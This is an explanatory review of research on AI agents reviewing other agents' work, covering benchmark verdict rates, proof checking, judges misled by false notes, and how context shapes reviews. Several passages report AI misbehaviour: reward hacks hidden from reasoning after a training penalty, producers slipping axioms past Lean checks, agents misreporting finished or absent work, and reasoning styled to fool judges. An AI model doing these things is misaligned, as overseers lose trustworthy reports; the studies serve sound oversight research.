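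The more important finding is that mistakes lasted and made later work worse. Only 14% to 33% of the tests that failed during a chain ever passed again. A request that started from code with an unnoticed mistake failed about twice as often as one that started from clean code. Part of that gap exists because requests that follow a mistake tend to be harder. But when three of the models started the same requests from the developers' own code, they failed 9 to 19 percentage points less often. Agent-written code that had passed the tests was nearly as good a starting point as the developers' code, so whether the code was correct mattered much more than who wrote it.

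### Ten models as reviewers

To test whether a second agent could have caught these mistakes, Cuadron and Gupta took 109 wrong implementations by each of the ten models and paired each one with a correct implementation of the same request by the same model. Each of the ten models then reviewed all 2,180 items.

Every review ran in a fresh container, an isolated computing environment, and nothing in the code's history identified its author. Reviewers could write and run their own tests, with up to 60 model calls, 45 minutes of tool running time and 90 minutes in total. They could accept, reject or abstain. Cuadron and Gupta do not print the review prompt or say whether reviewers received the specification.

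| Reviewer | Wrong code accepted | Correct code rejected | Pairs with both verdicts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0% | 7.8% | 18.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 88.9% | 2.8% | 9.7% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 90.5% | 1.2% | 3.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 92.4% | 3.5% | 6.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 92.9% | 1.2% | 6.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 94.4% | 1.2% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.8% | 1.6% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5.6 | 54.9% | 41.5% | 12.9% |
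| GPT-6.1 | 41.6% | 57.1% | 8.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4% | 58.4% | 8.6% |

Seven lenient models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code, and three strict ones, all from OpenAI, rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code. On average, 53% of the verdicts were right. The best reviewer, Claude Opus 5.5, had a balanced accuracy of about 0.58. Tossing a coin for every item would get both verdicts right in 25% of pairs, more than any of the models did, but it would also get both wrong in 25%.

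Suppose a team's agent makes 100 changes, 80 correct and 20 wrong. A lenient reviewer that accepts 85% of the wrong code and rejects 3% of the correct code approves about 95 changes, 17 of them wrong. An approved change therefore still has an 18% chance of being wrong, compared with 20% before review. A strict reviewer that rejects 65% of the wrong code and half of the correct code catches 13 wrong changes but also rejects 40 correct ones. About one in four of its rejections is right, compared with one in five if it rejected changes at random. This hypothetical reviewer is still a little better than the three strict models, which caught at most 60% of the wrong code.

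The strict models were more lenient with their own code, whether or not it was correct. Each accepted 68% to 82% of its own wrong implementations, compared with 37% to 52% of those by other models. They also rejected a smaller share of their own correct code.

This experiment is evidence against reviewers' own tests at least as much as against reading. The reviewers wrote tests that ran and exercised the code in 94% to 98% of reviews, and counting only those reviews changes none of the rates by more than two points. The tests failed the wrong implementation and passed its correct twin in only 2% to 13% of pairs.

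The errors were also hard for the reviewers to find. Every wrong implementation came from an agent that had declared it finished, usually after testing it, so most of the obvious mistakes were already gone. In 24% of the benchmark's failures, the new feature worked and the only fault was that existing behaviour broke, which a reviewer judging the new feature could easily overlook. A model that reran disputed failures attributed about 17% of all failures to hidden tests that were stricter than the specification or conflicted with it, so some of the code counted as wrong may have been correct.

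### Reading with the specification in hand

A second study, *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026), tested a reviewer that definitely had the specification and only read the code. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote short Python functions, and Dong kept those that passed a set of visible tests. Hidden tests then separated the defective functions from the correct ones. An OpenAI model read each function's specification, visible tests and code, and decided whether to block it. One reading blocked 10.7% of the defective functions. Eight separate readings together blocked 30.0% of the defective functions and 16.0% of the correct ones.

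But Dong also looked at 57 defective functions (out of 110) that three different auditing models had all missed. Two model raters agreed that in 44 of them, the specification did not settle the result that the hidden tests expected. This figure is tentative, because one of the raters was the agent that ran the research and Dong did the analysis after seeing the results. If it is roughly right, many of the misses came from missing information, and neither reading the code more carefully nor running it would have helped, because a reviewer who saw the output would still not know it was wrong.

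### Why OpenAI's reviewer improved

OpenAI's experience seems to contradict the BOBA-Bench result. Trębacz and colleagues report that GPT-5, given only the diff, found many serious problems but also raised many false alarms. It caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms when it could read the whole repository and run code. Training a model specifically for code review improved the results further. Inside OpenAI, authors change their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments.

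Both results can be true because the two evaluations measured different things. In OpenAI's evaluation, people judged whether individual comments were correct and important. BOBA-Bench checked each verdict on a whole implementation against hidden tests. A reviewer can make useful comments on many changes and still approve most of the faulty ones, particularly if its developers have tuned it to avoid false alarms, as OpenAI did. The lenient models on BOBA-Bench also seldom rejected correct code.

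OpenAI also can't say how many errors its reviewer misses. To study the effect of giving the reviewer less time, Trębacz and colleagues used problems that people had already identified, so the study didn't count missed errors that nobody else had noticed. They warn users not to treat a clean review as a guarantee.

The comparisons also differ. OpenAI compared a reviewer with tools to one without. Every reviewer on BOBA-Bench had tools, and they might have done even worse without them. OpenAI also added repository access and code execution together. Repository access mostly gives the reviewer more to read, so the improvement may come as much from better reading as from testing.

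### When someone else supplies the right test

Guo and colleagues gave their six older or smaller reviewers the result of each project's official tests. On 122 attempts that the researchers had not used to design the set-up, Llama 3.1 8B caught 98% of defective patches, up from 70%, and rejected none of the acceptable ones, down from 75%. GPT-4.1 and GPT-OSS-120B judged every attempt correctly. Larger reviewers did not consistently do better than smaller ones.

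This is less impressive than it sounds, because the reviewers were shown the results of the same official tests that defined which patches were correct, and only had to repeat them. Even so, Qwen-2.5 72B rejected 47% of the acceptable patches. In another set, of correct patches and empty submissions, the wrong rejections that the researchers examined came from misreading. The reviewer wrote that the official tests had failed while citing a result showing they had passed. Guo and colleagues recommend that a program act directly on a clear test result, instead of asking a small model to interpret it.

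For new work there are usually no official tests, so the researchers also built a version that could run in practice:

1. A program rejects empty patches and patches that introduce errors it can detect without running the code.
2. A model writes a test from the issue and the patch, and a program runs it on the old code. The test has to fail there because the requested behaviour is missing. A test that already passes can't show that the patch achieved anything.
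3. The program runs the test on the patched code. It rejects the patch if the test still fails and accepts it if the test passes.
4. Llama reviews anything still unresolved, and it may abstain.

The verdict on the Django patch depends on the choice of test. A test that gives the filter the word "yes" would fail on the old code and pass on the new code, so the program would accept the patch. A test that uses the number 1 would fail on both, so the program would reject the patch. Both tests are based on reasonable readings of the issue.

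The automatic steps settled only 36 of 121 new patches. The whole system caught 76% of the defective patches but also rejected 66% of the acceptable ones, and Llama made 19 of those 21 false rejections. Rejecting a patch because a generated test still failed on it was right 82% of the time, but accepting one because the test passed was right only 30% of the time. About 26% of all 121 patches were acceptable, so a single pass was very weak evidence. Guo and colleagues say that nobody should adopt their rule of accepting a patch after one pass.

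These results are consistent with the others, because execution helps a great deal when the test targets the behaviour in dispute and the expected result is correct. The reviewers on BOBA-Bench could run anything, but they had to work out for themselves what to run and what should happen.

### Tests written by the producer

An agent that misunderstands a request will usually test for the wrong thing. One BOBA-Bench chain comes from cleo, a Python library for building command-line programs. Request 8 asked for three decorators, labels that a programmer attaches to a function. Two of them had to register the function as a command when used alone. GPT-5.6 did this correctly. Request 9 asked for the three decorators to work together on one function.

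In its new conversation, GPT-5.6 found that the decorators had appeared only in the latest change, concluded that there was "no earlier decorator contract to preserve", and redesigned them. It tested them together and submitted the work after all 41 application tests passed. But the decorators no longer registered a command when used alone. The new request's hidden test passed, and only two hidden tests from request 8 detected the fault.

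Agents ran tests before 97% of their submissions on BOBA-Bench, but passing them made little difference. Submissions that followed a passing test run failed their hidden tests 8.3% of the time, compared with 8.6% for all submissions. In at least 43 of 300 failures sampled from earlier runs, one of the tests that caused the submission to fail was already failing when it last appeared in the agent's own output.

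Having someone else write the tests removes the producer's influence, but the tests can still be wrong. Cuadron and Gupta asked four models to write tests from the specification alone. The developers' correct code passed only 30% to 56% of these sets of tests. The tests caught 13% to 84% of wrong implementations, depending on the model, although those figures come from no more than 20 projects per model. Fresh sessions did much better in Sion and April's study, but they could add tests after reading the code, which was already correct.

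Good tests also cover only part of what the user wants. Cuadron and Gupta acknowledge that BOBA-Bench measures whether code passes fixed tests, not whether it matches the user's intent. In the heat-pump pipeline, a test could confirm that the report's total equals the bulletin's figure. But a report that wrongly included offices would still pass, because nobody had written a test for the client's "homes only" requirement.

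An outside check can be useful without being detailed. On BOBA-Bench, telling an agent only that its work had failed verification and letting it try once more raised the share of completed chains from 51% to 59%.

### Recomputing figures

A reviewer can often recompute what is in a report or dataset, even though neither can be run. Dong built 74 small scientific results, each consisting of a program, its inputs, a log of the run, a file of results and a report, and planted a fault in a copy of each. In 49 copies, the files were inconsistent with one another. In the other 25, the same wrong value appeared in the log, the results and the report.

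A program that traced every reported number to its source flagged all 49 inconsistent copies and none of the 25 consistent ones. It would pass the heat-pump report too, because €310 million appears in the bulletin. A model auditor flagged 23 of the 25 consistent copies, 21 of them for a sound reason, usually by working out the result from the code. In one case it calculated a value of 1 where the report gave 1,000. Rerunning the programs missed four faults, all in results so close to zero that the change fell within the allowed rounding difference.

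Here the model did more than read the report, since its calculations produced evidence that the report didn't contain. It was also less reliable than the program. It flagged 12 of the 74 results that were meant to be clean. Of those flags, 4 rested on bad arithmetic or a nonexistent error, and 8 identified real defects that Dong had introduced by accident.

Fixed checks and a model can also complement each other. Dong planted faults in 140 small data tables, then checked them with a model auditor and with a program that applied rules taken from the tables' documentation. The program caught 92, the model caught 65, and together they caught 112. The model missed every case of duplicated rows, which are easy for a program to count. But it flagged an average atomic radius of 1.6 picometres as impossible for three atoms whose radii spanned 135 picometres. The program had no rule for this fault,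 a change of unit. Dong cautions that the model's hand calculations may not scale to larger tables.

### Machine-checked proofs

A reviewer that sees only the finished file can settle whether a proof written in Lean is correct. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics, and a program can check every step of a Lean proof. If the check succeeds and the proof has no gaps or extra assumptions, the theorem follows as written. The reviewer does not need to know how the producer found the proof, because the file contains all the evidence.

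The system in *Ax-Prover* (Breen, Del Tredici and colleagues, 2026) has a verifier agent of this kind, which can open the proof file and run Lean's compiler on it. The verifier approves the proof only if the compiler reports no errors and the file contains no "sorry" (the word that marks an unproved step) or equivalent. The agent that writes the proof can run the same compiler, but it sometimes stops while errors remain, so the separate check is still useful.

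A producer can also cheat by adding the statement it was supposed to prove as an axiom, which Lean accepts without proof. In *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026), the acceptance check for proofs therefore rejects new axioms and several similar tricks.

Checking a proof in Lean doesn't establish that the theorem is the one somebody wanted. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates this with the standard result that every continuous function on a compact set, such as the closed interval from 0 to 1, attains its maximum. In a faithful Lean version, if the set isn't empty, it contains some point x where the function's value is at least as high as at every other point. One faulty version leaves out that condition, which makes the theorem false because an empty set has no highest point. No valid proof exists, so Lean would at least block the attempt.

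Another faulty version reverses the order of "some" and "every", so that for every point y, some point x has a value at least as high. This is trivially true, since x can be y itself. Lean would accept a one-line proof, and a reader who saw only that the file compiled might think it proved the real theorem. According to the paper, current systems for translating mathematics into Lean accept all three versions.

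Sometimes the translation hides the error a reviewer needs to find. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean to check them. Experts judged that it had misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps but 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In 12 cases, a student had made a small slip, such as multiplying matrices of incompatible sizes. The Lean version would not compile with the slip in it, so the system corrected the slip, despite instructions to preserve the student's meaning, and Lean checked the corrected step instead of the student's.

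Developers of these systems have responded by treating the statement as more important than the proof. *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) instructs its agent to leave a faithful statement unproved rather than weaken it, and describes wrong, vacuous or trivially true statements as the main way such translations fail. The logic project follows the same rule. It counts a faithful statement as progress even without a proof, and undoes any unfaithful statement even if it has been proved. When a proof stalls, its agents also try to prove the opposite, which can reveal that the statement is wrong.

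In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026), AI agents wrote every proof and line of code for a set of programs that check the answers of automated solvers. People don't review the code or the proofs, only whether each specification matches what was intended. Philipp doesn't take existing tools on trust either, having found errors in three proof checkers and five solvers that could make a false result look proved.

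Once reviewers approve a specification, the system blocks the coding agents from changing it, but Philipp acknowledges that this also protects a wrong specification. The specification for an early version of one checker did not yet cover the step that prints the verdict, so a copy with two of the exit instructions swapped passed formal verification and then printed "verified" every time it rejected something.

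## Does the producer's own account mislead the reviewer?

When no test or proof settles whether a piece of work is right, a reviewer may rely on the producer's explanation. Suppose the writer agent in the heat-pump pipeline reports that it assumed the trade association's latest total was for 2025. A reviewer with the bulletin would see at once that the assumption was wrong. But if the writer reports that it checked every total against the bulletin, the reviewer may skip the comparison that would have exposed the error.

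Both can happen because a production record mixes logged events, such as a test command and its output, with the producer's own reasoning, summaries and claims to have finished. The producer can't alter a logged result by describing it differently.

Estes and colleagues would check the producer's claims against the log. A program could compare "tests pass" with the logged test runs, and "focused fix" with the list of changed files. A small model would first have to pick out vaguer claims. Estes and colleagues also cite earlier work in which verifiers that read coding agents' records chose better patches, but the agents' reasoning could mislead the verifiers. In *Gaming the Judge* (2026), judged success exceeded true success by about 20 percentage points when only the style of an agent's reasoning differed.

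### A false verdict from an expert

A reviewer with tools could in principle ignore other people's opinions and check the work itself. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B do so when acting as judges. Each judge received the full record of an agent's run and tools to run code, query databases and inspect files, then decided whether the agent had completed its task. The runs came from five datasets covering web research, file handling, databases, terminal work and fixes to open-source software. Automatic checks supplied the correct verdicts.

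Each judge assessed each run three times, and the researchers took the majority verdict. They then repeated the process with one sentence added to the instructions, telling the judge that a domain expert had already reviewed the run and confidently reached the opposite verdict. Every judge reversed some of its correct verdicts on every dataset, up to 40% in the worst case. Sonnet reversed 18% on average. Even a hedged remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the run overturned about one in ten correct verdicts.

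In one run, an agent had to move 200 rows of data to a new database. The judge confirmed that all 200 had arrived, both with and without the false note, but with the note it failed the run anyway. This was typical of the Claude judges. In 75% of the correct verdicts that Opus abandoned, and 67% of those that Sonnet abandoned, the judge investigated, reached the right conclusion in its own words and then reversed it. The other two judges more often stopped checking early or invented evidence. (A panel of three models sorted the cases into these types.)

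The Claude judges also changed their verdicts more often when they took more steps. But the correlation is only about 0.2, and harder runs may need more steps, so this doesn't show that investigating makes a judge more deferential.

False claims of failure misled judges more than false claims of success did on four of the five datasets. On the fifth, a set of software fixes, judges were more easily persuaded to approve bad work than to reject good work.

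These results apply most directly to a pipeline that passes one reviewer's verdict to the next. They apply less directly to a producer's account, which doesn't come from an outside expert and usually claims success. On most of the datasets, claims of success had less effect than claims of failure. The false claim also had roughly half the effect when it appeared in the middle of the agent's record instead of in the judge's instructions.

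### Assurances and alarms

Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, found the opposite pattern when the false claims were about specific lines of code. Their auditors judged whether C or C++ functions had a security flaw. Each function came in two versions, from before and after the developers fixed the flaw. The auditors also saw notes from a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it.

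Liu and Gao included two kinds of false notes: false assurances that the flawed version already contained the missing safety check, and false alarms that the fixed version still lacked it. They compared each kind with true notes about the same operations, so that any difference would come from whether the notes were true.

DeepSeek's chat model found 64% of flawed functions when given false assurances, down from 75%. When given false alarms, it correctly cleared 79% of fixed functions, up from 67%. In a replication with seven other models, false assurances significantly reduced detection for four of them, by 13 to 19 points. False alarms did not significantly reduce accuracy in any of the eleven model set-ups.

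The DeepSeek model disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. This is probably because an alarm directs the model to a specific line, where it finds the check that the note said was missing and clears the function, while an assurance gives it a reason not to look. When a separate call asked it to check each claim, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances, so it could usually detect a false assurance but often didn't check unless asked.

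Neither kind of false note affected one of the seven models, Kimi K2.6, which flagged most functions. Alibaba's qwen-plus seemed unaffected at first but lost 11 points on a later sample. The DeepSeek model's 6-point loss on that sample could have been chance. True notes raised accuracy by about 2 points, which is indistinguishable from no effect.

Judges may have accepted false claims of failure in Brown's study but seen through them in Liu and Gao's because the claims differed in specificity. Brown's note did not name the requirements that were supposedly unmet, so no single check could refute it, while Liu and Gao's alarms each pointed to particular code. Neither study tested this explanation. If it is right, a reviewer is safer with specific complaints than with a verdict that gives no details, but specific assurances remain a problem, and a producer's account consists mostly of assurances.

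### Framing and earlier results

The wording of the review task also affects the verdict. Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, gave eight models identical code with different text around it and measured how many real vulnerabilities the models found. Each comparison had a reassuring version and an alarming one.

| What differed | Reassuring version | Alarming version | Average effect |
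|---|---|---|---|
| Framing of the task | Benefits of clearing safe code, or a request to verify compliance | Harm from missing a flaw, or a request to find violations | 33.2% |
| Earlier result | Code marked safe, or passed earlier checks | Code marked vulnerable, or failed earlier checks | 23.5% |
| Author | Senior engineer or established contributor | New hire or first-time contributor | 18.4% |

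The effect is the difference between the two versions in the share of vulnerabilities found, as a percentage of the share found with a neutral prompt. Of the 144 differences measured across models, wordings and programming languages, 133 were statistically significant. None of the 11 exceptions involved framing, and nine came from GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, mostly in the comparisons of authors.

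The context sometimes changed what a model found even when the average difference was small. In one comparison on C and C++ code, Claude caught 12 vulnerabilities only when the author was a new hire and 15 others only when the author was a senior engineer, so the differences nearly cancelled out. GPT-5.2 sometimes shifted in the opposite direction from the context, finding about 9 points fewer vulnerabilities when told that an earlier analysis had marked the code vulnerable.

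Alarming text didn't make the models better reviewers. It raised the share of vulnerable code they flagged and the share of safe code they flagged by about the same number of percentage points. When a model changed its verdict to "vulnerable", it sometimes cited a plausible but nonexistent flaw. The experiment limited explanations to ten words, which may have restricted the models' reasoning, so reviewers with more room to think might be less susceptible.

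Earlier scores can have a similar effect. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), seven of eight models gave lower scores when they received information from a previous evaluation, though the effect was weaker for code review than for the other tasks tested. This is a reason for a builder who wants a second opinion to withhold the first reviewer's score.

### Descriptions of work that isn't there

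A producer's account can be wrong without any intent to deceive, as when an agent describes a change it planned but never made. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, looked for such mismatches in 23,247 pull requests by five coding agents.

They scored each description with a formula based on whether its length suited the size of the change, whether the agent had changed the types of file the description mentioned, and whether the wording fitted the type of task. 406 pull requests, or 1.7%, scored low enough to count as highly inconsistent. The rate ranged from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. These figures are rough, because in a human-labelled sample the formula missed 45% of the clear mismatches and 26% of its flags were wrong.

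Two annotators then classified 432 descriptions with partial or serious mismatches. In 45.4% of them, the agent claimed changes that were absent from the code. Another 22.0% left out significant changes, and 18.8% were generic or placeholder text. These percentages cover only mismatched descriptions, so they don't measure how often agents' pull requests claim absent work. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found that agents' descriptions matched their code slightly better than people's did.

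Project maintainers accepted 28.3% of the 406 highly inconsistent pull requests, compared with 80.0% of the rest. Much of this gap comes from Copilot, which wrote 234 of the 406 and had only 3.4% of those accepted. Without Copilot's pull requests, the study's counts give acceptance rates of about 62% for the highly inconsistent group and 82% for the others. A poor description doesn't prove that the code is bad, so maintainers were probably right to accept some of the highly inconsistent pull requests.

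### Penalising what the model writes

Developers might try to make a producer's reasoning more honest by penalising signs of cheating in it during training. A training run at Google shows how this can backfire. Dragan and Popa (2026) report in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that a penalty meant for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well.

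A reward hack is a shortcut that earns a high training score without doing the task as intended. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures on these hacks from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, hacking-related words became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while hacking-related features of its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

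In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty caused the drop in the other run. It was a small run that did not contribute to any production model, so the effect may be larger or smaller in other training.

The reasoning was still somewhat useful afterwards, since the model mentioned nearly two thirds of its hacks there. But a reviewer that assumed the work was honest whenever the reasoning mentioned no hack would have been wrong more often than before. The solutions themselves still contained evidence of the hacks.

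### Warnings and separate checks

The cheapest remedy is to tell the reviewer not to trust what it reads. Brown and colleagues tried this and three other measures with Sonnet:

| Measure | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| One-line warning not to defer to earlier verdicts | 5% | 12% |
| Guidance distilled from the judge's past runs | 8% | 13% |
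| Checklist requiring evidence for each criterion | 16% | 19% |
| Second pass that audits failing verdicts | 16% | 29% |

The note always contradicted the judge's original verdict, so it was right whenever that verdict was wrong. Suppose a judge is right about 80 of 100 runs, and a note contradicts every verdict. At the rates in the table, the judge would abandon about 14 right verdicts and correct 6 wrong ones. With the one-line warning, it would abandon 4 and correct about 2. The warning helps here, but it could do more harm than good in a pipeline where the notes are usually right. Brown and colleagues also wrote the warning knowing exactly what the false note would look like, so it may work less well against other misleading text.

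Only about a third of the corrections came from a better investigation. In most of the others, the judge had no better grounds for its new verdict than for its old one.

Shah and colleagues saw a similar trade-off between catches and false alarms when they warned judges about the incomplete record of internet standards. Three of the four judges appeared to switch from relying on the record to relying on the documents, instead of weighing the two case by case.

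Liu and Gao's results are a reason to be cautious about any prompt that seems to work. When they reworded the analyser's assurances as claims to verify, detection under false assurances rose from 64% to 82%. But on new functions it rose only from 38% to 45%, which could be due to chance.

Moving the check into a separate step worked better. One call compared each claim with the code, and the auditor then saw the confirmed claims and a list of those the code contradicted. In a test on 300 new pairs of functions, with the hypothesis fixed in advance, this raised the DeepSeek model's detection under false assurances from 54% to 66%, without hurting performance when the notes were true. The 6-point gain for qwen-plus was not significant. In the development tests, removing the refuted claims without telling the auditor helped less than showing that they were false.

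### Committing to a verdict first

Another remedy is to control when the reviewer sees the account. Forensic scientists do this with a procedure called linear sequential unmasking. A fingerprint examiner who sees a suspect's print first may start to find its features in a smudged mark from a crime scene. Under the procedure, the examiner writes down the mark's features before seeing the suspect's print. The examiner can revise that description afterwards only within limits, and has to record each change.

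In the heat-pump pipeline, the reviewer would first get the report, the brief and the bulletin, and record its verdict and reasons. Then it would get the writer's explanation. The reviewer would therefore have compared the €310 million with the bulletin before reading any claim that the writer had checked every total. If the explanation revealed an assumption the reviewer had not considered, the reviewer could still act on it. An artifact-only review, such as the one in Song's *Cross-Context Review*, gives up this possible benefit. Saving the first verdict outside the conversation would let the pipeline's operator see what the explanation changed.

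Liu and Gao tried a version of this with model auditors. The model audited each function without the analyser's notes, then received them and reconsidered. Liu and Gao took the idea from research on people who use AI advice, where asking people to decide before they see the advice reduces over-reliance.

Commit-first was the only presentation Liu and Gao tried that made true notes measurably useful, raising accuracy by 5 points over showing the notes from the start. Under false assurances it also gained 5 points, while the separate check gained 13 on the same development set. Combining the two gained only 6. Liu and Gao did not repeat the commit-first test on new functions, and their earlier prompt had looked much better before it failed to replicate.

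A model's first verdict can also cause problems. In a pilot with 30 pairs of functions, Liu and Gao asked a model to revisit its verdict in light of the analyser's concerns. It judged 9 pairs correctly, compared with 11 when it just had the notes, and five of the seven verdicts it changed were false alarms about fixed functions. The notes in all these tests came from an analyser and concerned single functions, so the tests are only indirect evidence of what a reviewer would do with a producer's explanation of a whole piece of work.

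## How much context a reviewer needs and in what form

A builder who gives the reviewer context must still choose what to include. The heat-pump reviewer could get the bulletin, the brief, last year's report, a dozen search results and a model answer, but some of these would make its review worse. Kumar and colleagues mainly measured what a judge gains from seeing the source, but they also tested many of these choices one at a time. Nearly all the tests used a single judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and most ran only once, so the direction of each effect is more reliable than its size.

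### A correct answer beside the source

Many pipelines already have a reference answer, and showing it to the reviewer seems natural. For example, the news summaries in FRANK come with a human-written summary of the same article.

| Judge also saw | Precision | Correct sentences flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.544 | 80% | 0.565 |
| Reference summary | 0.535 | 85% | 0.552 |
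| Article | 0.739 | 31% | 0.769 |
| Article and reference | 0.579 | 70% | 0.618 |

The article raised precision by 0.195, but adding the reference removed 0.160 of that gain, or 82%. With the reference, the judge found 93% of the errors, up from 84%, but it also flagged more than twice as many correct sentences as before.

Kumar and colleagues suggest that this happens because a reference is only one of many acceptable summaries. A faithful sentence about something the reference leaves out has no support in the reference, so the judge reports it as an error. The article would have supported the sentence, but the judge may have compared the summary with the reference instead because that is easier than searching a longer text. This explanation is an interpretation, since the experiment shows only that the judge's false alarms when it had both the article and the reference resembled those when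 it had the reference alone.

A reference answer helped the judge when a question had only one right answer. On HaluEval's questions, the judge's balanced accuracy was 0.852 with the supporting knowledge and 0.919 with the reference answer instead. Part of the improvement comes from correct answers being easy to approve, since they repeat the reference. But the judge also caught slightly more wrong answers with the reference, 88%, up from 85%. This test was exploratory, though two repeats gave nearly the same result.

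References can also help with open-ended work when the judge's job is to pick the better of two responses. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this with 11 open models in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*. With a reference written by GPT-4o and instructions on how to use it, the models agreed with human annotators 79.1% of the time, compared with 73.7% under a similar prompt without a reference. Two older prompts that supplied the reference with little guidance reached 74.0% and 74.8%.

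The successful prompt tells the judge to discourage content that goes beyond the reference. This can be reasonable when choosing between two responses, but it is a mistake when listing the errors in a summary, and Gemini seems to have made it on FRANK. The heat-pump reviewer should therefore not get last year's approved report as evidence, although a verified total for a single figure would be safe.

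A similar mechanism may explain why the blind judge did worse on HaluEval when it saw the question. Kumar and colleagues interpret the result as the judge using its own guess at the answer as a reference. Adding the supporting knowledge cut the share of correct answers the judge flagged from 54% to 15%. The result is not a reason to hide the client's brief, because the brief contains a restriction that the report can break, while a factual question mostly identifies the topic.

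### The wrong source, and the right one among others

A reviewer can also receive a plausible document that has nothing to do with the work. Kumar and colleagues simulated this on RAGTruth by giving the judge a source of the same length from another item with the same kind of task. False positives rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer, compared with 7.5 when the judge had the true source.

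The judge also found more of the errors with the wrong source (76%) than with no source (61%), which a builder could easily mistake for an improvement. This is probably because little in the answer matched the wrong document, so the judge flagged more text and some of the extra flags were real errors. With the true source, it found 92%.

In the heat-pump pipeline, a bad link could give the reviewer the association's bulletin for a different country. A program can guard against this by checking that the reviewer's copy is the same file the researcher opened.

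Irrelevant documents did much less damage when the true source was also included. Adding two of them lowered the share of errors found from 92% to 90%, and adding ten lowered it to 87%. So a builder who isn't sure which of several documents a claim came from should probably include them all. This holds for documents of RAGTruth's length, but on HaluEval's long documents, the judge gained almost nothing even from the right source.

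### Excerpts, citations and digests

Another experiment kept the source the same but varied how the judge received it. It used 166 RAGTruth answers, 33 of which had no errors. The judge always had the question and a statement of what counted as an error.

| Form of the source | Errors found | False positives per error-free answer |
|---|---|---|
| Whole source | 92.7% | 3.36 |
| Only the three sentences nearest each claim | 90.8% | 3.73 |
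| Whole source, sentences numbered, citation required | 92.2% | 2.88 |
| Evidence linked to claims in a graph, written out as text | 97.9% | 18.39 |

Giving the judge only the nearest sentences, which made up 11% of the source, preserved 98% of the recall. When the judge got everything except those sentences, it still found 87% of the errors, but its false positives nearly tripled.

Requiring a citation for every complaint was the easiest way to improve precision. Over 33 error-free answers, false complaints fell from 3.36 to 2.88 per answer, or about 16 fewer in total, while the excerpts added about 12. Neither result met the threshold that Kumar and colleagues had set in advance. A citation rule also needs an exception for invented facts, because the source may contain no sentence that contradicts them. For these, the reviewer should be able to report that it found no support.

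Excerpts have two weaknesses that these averages don't capture. First, the sentence nearest a figure may not be enough to interpret it. If the word "forecast" appears only in the heading of the bulletin's table, a reviewer that gets just the row with €310 million will approve the error. Second, excerpts chosen to match the report's claims are a poor guide to what the report left out. Judging completeness seems to depend on the source more than judging other qualities does. The blind judge found 53% of errors on questions that called for every correct answer, compared with 71% on questions where any one answer would do. The source helped more on the first kind, though the difference in benefit narrowly missed significance (p = 0.052).

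Preprocessing the source for the judge did not work. The graph in the last row came from a program that tests whether each claim follows from the evidence. The program judged these answers well on its own, but Gemini produced 5.5 times as many false positives with the program's graph as with the whole source.

Asking the judge to restate a long document before judging a summary of it lowered accuracy from 0.700 to 0.665, even though most of the restatements were faithful. Restating the rubric at the same length did no better, so the drop may have come from the extra writing rather than from lost detail.

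### Stated requirements

To separate the effects of the question, the source and the stated requirements, Kumar and colleagues ran the same 166 answers with every combination of these inputs included or omitted. They calculated each input's Shapley value, its average effect over every order in which the inputs could be added.

The source accounted for the entire 32-percentage-point gain in errors found. The requirements removed about 3.6 false positives per error-free answer but did not help find more errors, and the question improved neither measure. The researchers interpret this to mean that requirements narrow what counts as an error, while the source supplies the evidence for one. They calculated these three effects after their planned prediction failed. That prediction had also covered the choice between a language model and the entailment program.

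Adding the requirements revealed no new errors in RAGTruth, where the marked errors are conflicts with a source. But on IFEval, where the errors are broken instructions, seeing the instruction roughly doubled the share of them that the judge found. For the heat-pump reviewer, the requirement "homes only" is evidence, just as the bulletin is.

A general list of possible errors is a poor substitute. Giving the IFEval judge a taxonomy of 25 constraint types raised its detection rate for broken constraints by 7.7 percentage points, but also raised its false alarm rate by 19 points.

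### Extra material in code review

Code reviewers face the same choices on a larger scale, because a repository can contain thousands of files. In *Improving LLM-Based Go Code Review through Issue-List Generation and Context Augmentation*, Sun, Guan and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-V3 review 1,438 changes to Go programs. A review counted as successful if at least one of its comments led another model to make exactly the revision the developers had made.

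When the reviewer saw only the change, 21.8% of reviews succeeded. Adding about 150 random lines from files in the same commit raised this to 23.0%. Adding the same amount of selected code instead, made up of the surrounding function and similar passages from those files, raised it to 25.6%. Also adding definitions and uses of the names in the change lowered it to 24.9%.

In one case, a similar passage helped the model notice that an argument should have been "tls" instead of "http", but the model no longer mentioned this when the definitions were added. The overall drop is only about 10 reviews, though, and under a simpler prompt the fullest context did slightly better than the rest. The evidence that context selection matters is stronger than the evidence that adding a third kind of context hurts.

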